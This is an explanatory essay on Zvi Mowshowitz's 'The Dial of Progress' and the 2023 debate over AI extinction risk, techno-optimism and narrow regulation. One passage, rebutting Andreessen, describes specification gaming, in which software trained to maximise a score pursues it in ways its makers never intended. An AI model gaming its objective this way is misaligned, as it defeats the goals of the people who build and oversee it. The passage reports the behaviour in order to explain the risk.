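# "The Dial of Progress": Zvi Mowshowitz on why caution about AI is heard as opposition to progress

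## What the essay says and what prompted it

"The Dial of Progress" is an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger, on why capable advocates of technology react so badly to warnings about artificial intelligence. He published it in mid-June 2023 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated the dangers of AI. Two thinkers he admired, the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, had just answered such warnings with arguments that seemed to him "bizarrely poor". He did not think either man was stupid or ill-meaning. He guessed that both believed a society has, in practice, a single dial for how freely people may build and try things, and that every public argument turns it up or down. On this view, a call for restraint on AI is also a call for restraint on everything else.

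### The statement and two replies

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for extinction risk from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. More than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals joined them, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In March more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The May statement contained no specific demand, which helped so many rivals agree on it.

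Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution, replied within days in his Bloomberg column, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*. He argued that the statement would probably produce more backlash than assent. He thought using the word "extinction" would put national security officials in charge of the subject, and since their job is to defeat foreign rivals, they would conclude that the United States must build faster. (Cowen himself favours American dominance in AI.) He also wrote that the signers were clustered on the West Coast, in Toronto and in Britain, so a congressional chief of staff would ask where the community bankers and car dealers were. Finally, he objected that the signers recommended nothing, whereas scientists who had spotted an asteroid heading for Earth would bring a plan for deflecting it.

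These are reasonable enough as remarks about politics, and the first describes a real way for a warning to backfire. But nearly all of them concern how people would receive the statement. Cowen's only comment on whether the signers were right about the danger is "and I do not." Mowshowitz first reacted in his early June newsletter, *AI #15: The Principle of Charity* (2023), where he called the reasons bizarre and said he could make no sense of them as claims about AI. He asked whether Cowen really thought that leading developers increase the danger by saying it exists, and whether the organisers should have looked for car dealers in Republican districts.

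Andreessen's reply, on 6 June, was longer and angrier. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he was writing with a political audience in mind. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. In most of the essay he promises benefits, including a patient tutor for every child, faster science and higher wages. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI could cause human extinction "a profound category error". He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

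The usual reply is that a program does not have to be alive to pursue an objective in ways its makers never intended. Engineers who train software to maximise a score have often seen this behaviour, which they call specification gaming. The same issue of *AI #15* pointed readers to a catalogue of cases collected by the researcher Victoria Krakovna. The extinction argument is about how capable such a system might become and whether anyone could correct it, and the toaster comparison addresses neither question. The essayist Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's text, pointed out a related inconsistency. The opening pages describe AI as infinitely compassionate, but a few pages later it is only code that wants nothing.

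Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific, because those who hold it offer no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong. That is a fairer demand, but his own forecast that AI will save the world meets it no better. He then suggests that some who warn about AI are boasting about the importance of their own work, that others are paid to be gloomy, and that the movement as a whole resembles a Californian cult. Mowshowitz passed on C. S. Lewis's name for this way of arguing, "Bulverism", in which a critic speculates about why people make a claim instead of asking whether it is false.

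Mowshowitz drafted detailed rebuttals of both pieces for his newsletter, then deleted them because he decided they missed the point. He promised to explain the following week what he thought was going on. The resulting essay, "The Dial of Progress", contains almost no refutation of Cowen or Andreessen. Mowshowitz assumes their arguments are bad and offers a theory of why they made them, which is close to the fault he had just reported in Andreessen. In his defense, he had answered an earlier post of Cowen's on AI line by line that spring, and in the essay he asks both men to correct him if he has their reasons wrong.

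### The shared complaint

The theory starts from a grievance Mowshowitz shares with both of them. In rich countries, anyone who wants to put up a building, run a power line or sell a new medicine needs consent from a series of officials, neighbours and courts, and any of them can refuse. Mowshowitz calls each place where a project can be blocked a veto point. Econlib's review of Marc Dunkelman's book *Why Nothing Works* gives one version of the complaint. When rules stop markets from building homes, it argues, rents become unaffordable and people become homeless, and when rules hold up new drugs, patients wait decades for cures that might have reached them in years or months.

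People who hold this view usually point to a slowdown in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew fast for much of the early twentieth century and slowed around 1970. How much of the slowdown regulation caused is unsettled. *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists over-regulation as one theory alongside changed social attitudes and the exhaustion of the easy discoveries, and adds that nobody knows. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey emphasizes entrenched institutions that keep new ideas from transforming society. But he also says, in the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, that he does not think every technology is good, so one can believe the complaint and still want some things restrained.

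Mowshowitz believes most of it. He describes both ends of the dial fairly even-handedly. At a high setting, people build and invent without asking permission, but accidents happen, workers lose jobs, and something may go horribly wrong. At a low setting, some accidents never occur and established interests prosper, but the economy levels off. The harms of a low setting are harder to notice because nobody sees the houses and cures that were never created. His example that month was the self-driving car. He wrote in *AI #15* that regulators and the public treat it as far more dangerous than it is compared with human drivers, although it threatens only people on the road, and so they forgo enormous benefits.

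AI had escaped most of this. In 2023 a company could train and release a language model without the kind of approvals needed to build a block of flats. Mowshowitz thinks this explains why the replies were so heated. Techno-optimists, who believe that new technology is the main source of human welfare and that society now restricts it too much, were losing nearly everywhere else. They had come to see AI as their last good hope, and now its own inventors were asking for rules.

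### The argument in five steps

Mowshowitz presents the model in loose, quick prose. Laid out as an argument, it runs as follows.

1. Civilisation needs progress. If restrictions spread across every field, it stagnates and in the end perishes; if they recede, it prospers.
2. Public debate cannot carry detail. Whatever a speaker says, the audience hears one of two messages, which Mowshowitz labels Yay Progress and Boo Progress.
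3. The best policy would be freedom almost everywhere, with a narrow exception for the one activity that might kill everyone. But the public hears a plea for that exception as Boo Progress.
4. The rules that follow are therefore the wrong ones. Within AI they favour insiders and hamper useful everyday products without guarding against extinction. They also make restrictions in other fields easier to win, an effect that may be called spillover, and a society under more restrictions makes worse decisions about AI too.
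5. So a person who wants humanity to do well should praise progress in public by whatever means work, judging each statement by its effect on the dial and not by its accuracy. Work on extinction risk should go on quietly, among officials, security experts and others in a position to help.

The fifth step is meant to explain June 2023. If Cowen and Andreessen accept it, rebutting their arguments in detail is a waste of time, because they never meant those arguments to withstand scrutiny. Cowen's column fits this explanation well, since it has four words on the danger and a long discussion of how Congress would take the statement. But the fit is weak evidence, because a columnist who thought the danger imaginary and the politics interesting could have written the same piece.

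The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Someone who accepts the other premises does not have to think extinction risk is small, only that public pleas will not reduce it. But if clumsy rules would reduce the risk a little, the fifth step depends on how large the risk is. A reader who puts it at one in ten might give up a good deal of housing and medicine for a modest reduction. The fifth step follows regardless of the size of the risk only if the rules have no effect on it or make it worse.

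The belief Mowshowitz attributes to these men is about audiences and legislatures, and someone could hold it while privately regarding AI as the most dangerous thing ever built. The five steps don't imply that AI is like housing or electricity, or that a society should treat all technologies the same way. Mowshowitz writes that "Progress is no use if you are dead," and for that reason, in the third step, a believer in the single dial would choose the narrow exception if he could get it.

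Andreessen describes AI as "a computer program like any other", which people will own and control as they have every earlier technology, and Cowen says flatly that he sees no extinction risk on the present course. Under Mowshowitz's theory, these statements are advocacy and therefore weak evidence of what either man thinks. Mowshowitz treats Robin Hanson, an economist and a colleague of Cowen's, as a different case. Hanson openly wants the dial at its maximum and expects machines with values unlike ours to replace biological humans. He regards those machines as our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse, so his position does not depend on any theory about which messages the public can take in.

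### How much of it Mowshowitz accepts

Mowshowitz fully accepts the first step, and goes further than most people who worry about AI would. He writes that if he controlled the dial, he would turn it as high as it goes on any practical margin, even if it also governed AI. He concedes that in some futures this gets everyone killed, perhaps sooner than otherwise. He would take the gamble because he thinks a prosperous society, whose members have time to think and something to look forward to, would make better choices about everything, including AI. He would prefer a separate dial for AI, because turning every other field up to eleven would reduce the pressure to keep AI at ten.

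Mowshowitz grants the second step in part. He says the single dial "somewhat exists" and that there is a lot of truth in the model, but he points out that some detail got through during the Covid pandemic even though two blunt camps were fighting over one setting. He has similarly mixed views on the third step. In early June the journalist Matthew Yglesias had remarked that one side of the AI debate kept saying that AI has special properties, while the other kept repeating the standard libertarian objections to regulation. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz noted that, unusually, many of those asking for rules agreed with the libertarians about regulation in general and were arguing for an exception. The people then taking part could therefore at least hear the case for a narrow exception. He doubted that this would last, and expected "a massacre" once ordinary politics arrived, with its policies built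 on bad models of what they would do.

Mowshowitz qualifies his position most on the fourth step, for which Andreessen supplies the best argument. Andreessen notes that economists describe reform movements as alliances of "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the sincere Christians who wanted alcohol banned in the 1920s and the smugglers who grew rich when Congress banned it. In AI, the Baptists are those who believe in the danger, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who want a government licence and no new competitors. Andreessen says the Bootleggers tend to win, even when the Baptists are right. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, saying that Congress passed it to deal with banks that were too big to fail and that those banks are now much larger.

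Some of Mowshowitz's own reporting in *AI #15* points the same way. The Center for AI Safety had followed its one-sentence statement with three proposals: legal liability for harms, closer scrutiny by regulators and human oversight of automated systems. He observed that they were aimed more at everyday harms than at extinction. Hanson, after listening to people involved in drafting rules behind the scenes, predicted that less than a fifth of their effort would go to extinction or mass job loss. Mowshowitz did not dispute the forecast. He replied that he would judge a proposal by its results, and that a rule aimed mostly at other problems could still do some good, though he could also imagine a set of rules worse than none. He thought only a narrow range of rules would work and that ordinary politics would tend to miss it.

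But Mowshowitz does not treat failure as certain. He suspects that some of those who insist good rules are impossible say so to make them impossible and to persuade worried people to give up. If enough capable people adopt that view, nobody is left to work out which rules would succeed, and the fourth step comes true because they believed it.

He mostly rejects the fifth step. He can see how someone who believes the first four might start treating arguments as soldiers, using them for the damage they do without asking whether they are true. He still asks them to stop, whatever the other side is doing, partly for the sake of honesty and partly for a practical reason. If advanced AI is as dangerous as he fears, only carefully designed measures will help, and nobody can design them in a debate where the ablest participants have stopped caring whether their statements are accurate. He doesn't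 object to quiet work on extinction risk, and the bargain he offers techno-optimists at the end of the essay includes shifting more of the effort to that work.

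## Can a society restrain one technology and leave the rest free?

The five-step argument rests on two claims that can be tested against experience: that the public cannot understand a call to restrain only one technology, and that restrictions on one technology spread to others. If both are false, a person who fears AI and wants more building can say so in public without losing anything. Cowen and Hanson argued over the first claim in the spring of 2020, in a debate about the coronavirus.

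### Covid and the blunt message

In mid-February 2020 Hanson suggested on his blog that society might deliberately expose particular people to the new coronavirus at particular times. He was more worried than most, according to *Heterodoxy in an Emergency* on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. He thought the virus probably could no longer be stopped, and he knew that hospitals could treat only so many patients at once. By March he was calling the idea variolation, after the old practice of giving people a small dose of smallpox to protect them from it. Young, healthy volunteers would take a small dose of the coronavirus and isolate until they were no longer infectious. Hanson argued that this could cut deaths by a factor of between three and thirty, and he defended the idea in a live debate with Mowshowitz on 29 March.

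Cowen had attached the phrase "Hansonian Netherlands" to an article about the light Dutch lockdown, which was letting large numbers of people catch the virus at a controlled pace. Hanson protested that he had argued only for infection combined with isolation. On 31 March Cowen replied that he had edited the phrase, but that in practice Hanson's plan would amount to the Dutch one. Everything "gets filtered through public choice", he wrote, using the economists' term for explaining politics by what voters, officials and politicians each stand to gain. Hanson answered that he was not proposing a government programme and mainly wanted the state to let small groups do this if they chose. Asked whether merely allowing it would lead governments to let the epidemic spread unchecked, Cowen said yes. "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent," he wrote, and they had to be fairly universal.

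Cowen already held the second step of the argument three years before the dispute over AI, when he applied it to a colleague's proposal. He gave no evidence for it, and no government tried the plan, so nobody learned whether he was right. Variolation was also unusually hard to communicate. A listener who caught half of the message would hear "infect people" and miss "then isolate them", and would come away with nearly the opposite of what Hanson meant. If people half-hear a plea to restrain the most powerful AI, they come away wanting to restrain AI in general. That distortion, which techno-optimists complain of, is real but milder.

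Mowshowitz gives the best evidence against a pure version of the model. During Covid, one camp called for doing more and the other for a return to normal, yet the advice on masks, cleaning surfaces, meeting outdoors and especially dangerous activities such as singing gradually became more sensible. He credits the people who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the dumb one, because without them officials have no incentive to pick the sensible version.

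One commenter on LessWrong blamed the bluntness on the people sending the messages. Officials announced that masks did not work when they could have said that supplies were short and health workers needed them most. Later they announced that masks worked, when the honest message was that the evidence was incomplete but every prevented infection counted. In the commenter's view, elites on both sides assumed that the public was too stupid to follow, and simplified their messages until they were wrong. The advice later improved, which somewhat supports this reading, since a public that could understand only "more" or "less" could not have used better advice about singing. But the improvement was slow, and the two camps remained after it.

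### How one restriction might lead to another

Restrictions on one technology might spread to others even if the public understands the differences between them. Mowshowitz explained why he expects this in an episode of EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, recorded on 27 June 2023. He argued that each new requirement to ask permission strengthens the faction that wants more such requirements and sets a precedent for the next one. A legislator who has to justify a new permit can point to a neighbouring industry that already needs one.

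Precedents probably have the most influence on similar technologies. A licence for large language models is an obvious model for licensing image generators, but a poor argument for limiting the height of apartment blocks. This is a problem for the fourth step, because much of the harm it attributes to AI rules is lost housing, energy and medicine. It is easy to believe that one AI rule leads to others, but a spillover into housing would need the other half of the mechanism, a general faction in favour of permits that grows with each win in any field.

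Roberts offered an amendment that makes such a faction easier to imagine. He thinks people are really divided over control, not progress. That explains why techno-optimists might hear Mowshowitz as an opponent even though he supports building houses and power lines, because he is asking for control. It also fits how people describe themselves, since hardly anyone claims to be against progress but plenty of people say they want an industry under firmer control.

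History also complicates Roberts's version. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack pointed out that the years from 1910 to 1960, a time of enormous technical change, were also the era of the New Deal, strong trade unions and Keynesian economic policy. If the state can grow that much while technology advances rapidly, control and progress are not opposite ends of one scale. A techno-optimist can fairly answer that a welfare state is a different kind of control from a neighbour's veto over a building, but this is the sort of distinction the public supposedly cannot make.

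### Fields that stalled by themselves

The most common objection on LessWrong was historical. One commenter observed that society slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering while other technologies continued to advance. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, makes the same case at length. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 was completed until 2023. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply about 56% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. American economic growth was probably slower as a result, but other industries kept it going.

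AI Impacts adds several more cases. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, though no law explicitly forbids it. Regulators have nearly ended human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. In China, the authorities arrested a researcher who had genetically modified human beings.

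These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a society must stop everything to stop one thing. They are much weaker evidence against a milder spillover, in which each restriction makes the next one easier to win. The nuclear regulator dates from the mid-1970s, soon after productivity growth slowed. A believer in the dial could reply that nuclear power was one of many things that declined together, while computing kept advancing because nobody had thought to regulate it. A list of stalled fields can't settle the question because it doesn't show whether one restriction helped bring about the next.

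The nuclear case also supports the techno-optimists on one point. Rules meant to make reactors safe expanded until new reactors were uneconomic. Someone afraid of extinction might be content to see that happen to the most powerful AI systems, but would need some reason to think the rules would stop tightening before they reached translation software and medical tools. AI Impacts suggests that hardware could provide a limit. The most advanced models need a great deal of computing hardware, only a few companies can make its critical parts, and most proposed rules concern that hardware. But AI research is easy to do remotely, and anyone who has a finished system can copy it like other software. AI Impacts also concedes that successful bans take a concerted effort. Some bans fail even then. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty against developing biological weapons and kept developing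 them.

Another reader on Mowshowitz's Substack objected that people already make exceptions without noticing. Most people think the state should regulate superweapons, the reader wrote, and they do not count that kind of innovation as "progress". The essay's own example of chemical weapons fits this. Mowshowitz lists them among the things that a society with several dials might restrain while it built more houses, and few people see a ban on poison gas as an attack on chemistry. If the reader is right, whether people accept limits on the most powerful AI depends on how they classify it. The Center for AI Safety's statement grouped it with pandemics and nuclear war, while Andreessen called it a computer program like any other, which puts it among the things that a free society leaves alone.

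Mowshowitz allows for some exceptions. When a reader objected that Cowen aims for nuance on immigration and the proper role of the state, Mowshowitz replied that the theory "doesn't allow actual zero nuance", and that Cowen was right to fear a backlash when reformers go too far. The concession is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can attribute exceptions that survive to nuance and still count those that fail as evidence of the dial.

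Two further comments on LessWrong consider what would follow if the model were true. One reader argued that the number of dials depends on how people behave, so there will be more than one if enough people refuse to treat every question as a vote on progress. As with money and borders, nobody can abolish the single dial alone, so this point is more encouraging for a movement than for a single blogger. The other comment is harder to answer for techno-optimists who want the dial at its maximum. It says that if human beings really cannot tell one technology from another, they cannot safely handle technologies that grow steadily more dangerous, and perhaps they should turn the dial down.

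### Experiments on risk and benefit

Psychologists have found something like a dial, though for individual technologies rather than progress as a whole. People tend to judge riskier technologies as less beneficial. Actual risk and benefit ought, if anything, to rise together, because a very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, while a useless and dangerous one seldom survives. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgments from one overall feeling about a technology.

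Their first experiment tested the effect of time pressure. Fifty-four students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and solar power. About half of them had roughly five seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings, where zero means no relation and −1 means perfect opposition. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and close to zero without it. Public debate is usually hurried, so this gives the second step some support, but it also suggests that the bluntness comes partly from time pressure and would ease if people had longer to think.

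In the second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read about only one quality, such as high benefit or low risk. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not described any. Reading that a technology had high benefits likewise tended to lower students' ratings of its risk. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only about half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

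Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology was risky lowered its perceived benefit by about one point out of ten, and reading that it was beneficial lowered its perceived risk by about 0.6. Reading that it had little benefit did not make it seem more dangerous. They caution that neither study proves that feeling is the cause. People may, for instance, take "risky" to mean "bad".

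For AI, these results make one part of the fourth step plausible. A warning that AI could kill everyone will probably lead some listeners to think less of AI tutors and AI medicine as well. The results cannot show whether it would also change their views of housing. Every participant read the same kind of text about all three technologies, so we can't even tell whether bad news about nuclear power put anyone off natural gas. A proper test would be to tell people that AI is dangerous and then ask them about apartment blocks or new drugs. The first experiment suggests that people who form one crude impression of each technology can still judge some technologies much more favorably than others. The unhurried students gave solar power 6.21 out of 7 for benefit and 1.55 for risk, and gave cigarettes 1.79 and 6.33.

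### Three state laws and a proposed ban

In 2025 and 2026, three American states enacted something close to a narrow exception, with laws that apply to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

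This is a better result than the "massacre" that Mowshowitz, writing in 2023, expected from ordinary politics. California's law shows that a legislature can confine a rule to the few companies whose models might be most dangerous. New York's does so with an explicit revenue threshold, which excludes small firms. Illinois's adds a more demanding duty without covering more companies. Each law requires more than the one that took effect before it, as the precedent half of spillover would predict, but the requirements fall on the same few companies.

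These laws may have stayed narrow because they are mild. They require companies to publish a framework, report accidents and submit to audits, but they don't require a permit, so a company can comply fully and still build whatever it likes. The fourth step is about rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, and these laws don't show whether such rules would stay as narrow.

California offers a small counterexample to the idea that restricting AI leads to restrictions in other fields. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53, an AI law, and SB 79, which lets developers put up taller apartment buildings near public transport. The governor signed both in the autumn of 2025, less than two weeks apart. The same politicians tightened the rules on AI and loosened them on housing, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

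The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a much harder test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not enacted it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that exists today. If that is right, the bill is an example of what techno-optimists fear, because a restriction meant for the most dangerous systems would also cover ordinary ones. But Reason also reported that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, so at least one sponsor evidently distinguishes between a broad ban and a narrow one.

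The party affiliations of its backers are less encouraging. In 2023 Mowshowitz remarked that there was almost no partisan split over AI, but Sanders, an independent, caucuses with the Senate Democrats, Casar is a Democrat, and Democrats govern all three states. This is evidence only about politicians, and voters may be less divided. But the Covid camps also took time to form. A reader on Mowshowitz's Substack recalled that people were slow to settle into their positions on masks and vaccines, and that many on both sides have since forgotten that Donald Trump supported vaccination. If restraint on AI becomes one party's cause, its supporters will find it harder to keep the exception narrow, because many people will judge it by which party supports it.

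## Does the model describe the techno-optimists?

Cowen and Andreessen may believe that voters can't judge nuclear power and AI separately, and may argue accordingly, even if that belief is false. Both men have written a great deal about technology, so readers can compare Mowshowitz's theory with what the two have written.

### Strategy, habit and mood

"The Dial of Progress" proposes that techno-optimists know their arguments about AI are blunt and choose them because they expect the public to miss anything subtler. About two weeks later, on EconTalk, Mowshowitz gave a milder account, saying that most of these people are not Machiavellian. In this account, they have watched regulators delay useful things for decades, have learned to oppose new rules on sight, and sincerely apply the same rule of thumb to AI.

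Cowen had already suggested another possibility, which he called "mood affiliation," on his blog in 2011. A person first chooses a mood, such as optimism, and then gathers opinions that suit it. One of his examples was people who are pleased that air and water have become cleaner and therefore dismiss well-founded accounts of particular environmental problems, feeling that any pessimistic claim needs an answer. Mowshowitz makes much the same complaint about the replies to the extinction statement on AI.

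These explanations predict different behavior. A strategist might privately think AI is very dangerous, and would talk differently off the record. Someone acting from habit has a reason, roughly that regulators do more damage than the mistakes they prevent. That person ought to reconsider if it turns out that mistakes with AI can't be corrected. Someone led by a mood has no fixed reason, and if one argument fails, will switch to another with the same tone, even if the two conflict.

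One reader on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack wondered whether an intelligent believer in a single dial would ever admit in private to what they were doing and explain why. The reader had tried such conversations and received only "a sad, pitying look". Such an admission would be the best evidence for the strategic reading. Without one, the case depends on how well the theory fits what people publish.

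### Cowen and Hanson

Mowshowitz says Cowen denies arguing this way. The denial is weak evidence, since a strategist would also deny it, but a theory compatible with every denial is hard to test. Cowen's earlier writing is better evidence. In March 2023, before anyone had asked him to sign anything, he wrote a long post on existential risk and AI. He argued that nobody can foresee where a transformative technology will lead, just as nobody could have predicted the effects of the printing press. He thought that people who reason step by step to a prediction of extinction were persuading themselves that the future is more predictable than it is. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

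The obvious reply, which Mowshowitz made at the time, is that if nobody can predict the outcome, nobody can predict that it will be good. But Cowen's post makes a real argument about AI, addressed to readers who enjoy complicated ones. This suggests that he holds his view of extinction risk sincerely, whatever messages he thinks Congress can absorb. His later writing doesn't treat AI as an ordinary tool either. In April 2025 he wrote that he considered OpenAI's model o3 to be artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The next month he and Avital Balwit, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on how people will find meaning once machines outdo them at intellectual work. So if habit explains Cowen's view, it is a habit of distrusting long forecasts rather than of treating AI as an ordinary tool.

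A reader on Mowshowitz's Substack offered a more elaborate theory, based on the philosopher Leo Strauss's idea that an author may hide a message for careful readers. The reader suggested that Cowen might have wanted to draw attention to AI, avoid being labeled a doomer and push worried people to find better talking points. Mowshowitz thought this too clever to work. To improve their arguments, Cowen would have to give advice they could use, and Mowshowitz saw no use in suggestions such as building models as detailed as those of climate science. He added that Cowen is more direct and far more helpful in person. That is slight evidence that what Cowen writes differs from what he tells people, but the difference concerns advice on persuasion and doesn't show that he secretly fears extinction.

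Hanson, who states his view openly, corrected the essay's account of it in the same comments. Mowshowitz had written that Hanson expected human extinction. Hanson objected that he expects our descendants to change greatly over the long run, and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we differ from them. Mowshowitz answered that Hanson seemed to expect computer programs to replace us, and much sooner than in a million years. But he apologised for not having checked, and reworded the passage to say that the machines "mostly do not share our values" and that "extinction" is Mowshowitz's own word for the result. Hanson still thought "mostly" was too strong, and didn't see why the speed of the change affected whether it should be called extinction.

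The speed of change matters to the people alive at the time, however it affects the meaning of the word. Over a million years of gradual change, no generation has to make way for its successors before it dies of old age. A replacement within decades might not give living people that assurance. But this is an argument about which futures are worth wanting, and Hanson conducts it openly, down to the choice of a single adverb. If he were choosing words for their effect on the dial, he probably wouldn't draw attention to the part of his view that most people find alarming.

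### Andreessen and his manifesto

Andreessen is the hardest of the three to place. He states the habit reading nearly perfectly in his June 2023 essay. As SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised it, each new technology provokes Luddites and a moral panic, and AI is the latest case. He accepted scepticism as long as it does not become hysteria. If he dismisses worries about AI because of this pattern, he ought to welcome someone who shares his dislike of regulation and can explain why AI might break it.

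Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen on his podcast a few months earlier, was such a person. He published a point-by-point reply that same month. He agreed that people exaggerate the dangers of misinformation and inequality from AI, that regulation often backfires, and that it would be bad for China to take the lead. His one disagreement was that developers may fail to control systems at least as capable as people. He thought Andreessen had answered that worry with aphorisms and remarks about the motives of those who hold it. Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. Mowshowitz's theory explains this well, since it implies that detailed rebuttal is pointless. But famous people block critics for many reasons, and Andreessen may simply have been irritated.

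Four months later, Andreessen (2023) stated his beliefs more fully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, mostly in short sentences that begin "We believe". The manifesto matches the first step of Mowshowitz's argument almost word for word. Andreessen writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that a society that stops growing falls into internal fighting, collapse and finally death. He argues that technology is the only permanent source of growth because population and natural resources have limits. Spillover also appears in a passage on energy, where he warns that the "same bad ideas" that in effect outlawed nuclear fission will be used against fusion, which he wants built.

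Andreessen's manifesto allows no narrow exception for AI. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Delay would lead to deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented. But he leaves out the deaths a catastrophe would cause, and readers can't weigh one against the other without some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Near the end he names his enemies, among them "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". He also says that society has suffered a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation under various names, including "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics and the limits of growth. That list is strong evidence that a prominent techno-optimist hears warnings about AI as Boo Progress. He groups people who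 want less energy use with people like Mowshowitz, who want far more.

The list shows that Andreessen thinks along a single dial, but not that he does so on purpose. The manifesto would be an odd product of strategy. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he "jumps the shark" in the closing pages, which a calculating advocate would have left out. The manifesto also conflicts with his June essay, which described AI as a computer program like any other and dismissed the idea that it might come alive as absurd. In October, he wrote that engineers were "literally making sand think" and that an "intelligence takeoff" would raise human abilities to unimagined heights. Habit alone doesn't explain both descriptions, since a rule of thumb for ordinary technology presupposes that the technology is ordinary. Both do express a favorable attitude toward AI, however,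 because he calls it ordinary when responding to claims of danger and miraculous when explaining what it is for.

Some admirers would say that the manifesto is meant to set a mood. The pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis told Andreessen that it confirmed the main lesson of his own book, *The Conservative Futurist*. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis says that what people believe about technology affects what they achieve with it. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to spread optimism, and can do so honestly because they think the optimism is justified. This is the strategic reading without the cynicism, but it still has the weakness that Mowshowitz complained of, because a writer whose main aim is to keep spirits up will be slow to notice serious dangers.

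Several commenters on LessWrong thought the theory too generous to Andreessen. One said that he normally made weak arguments, so these needed no special explanation. Another pointed to his financial interest. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures from The Information that TIME repeated. An investor with that portfolio gains from public enthusiasm and loses from a licensing system, whether or not a dial exists. But financial interest is a poor guide to who is right, and it doesn't predict what people will argue, since the heads of the largest AI companies had more at stake than Andreessen and still signed the extinction statement.

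Housing is more awkward for him. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* counts "It's Time to Build" among his three seminal essays. In that 2020 essay, he complained that America no longer built enough homes in the cities where people wanted to live. Two years later, Jerusalem Demsas reported in The Atlantic that he and his wife had written to the town of Atherton, California, where they own property, to oppose zoning for blocks of flats. They declared their "IMMENSE objection" and cited home values, noise and traffic. Techno-optimists blame this kind of local opposition for stagnation. The letter is weak evidence about his view of AI, since plenty of people sincerely support building but dislike it next door. It does show that he can favour building in general while opposing a particular project that would affect him, a distinction he doesn't allow people worried about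 AI.

### Optimists who care about direction

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 in an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay usually does great harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as much as its speed. He wants to accelerate inventions that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He calls this programme d/acc, where the d stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He considers AI an exception because it may become a new kind of mind, more capable than ours. In January 2025 he proposed that, as a last resort, governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Few opponents of technology have asked for anything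 so drastic, yet Buterin also wants to speed up nearly all other technology.

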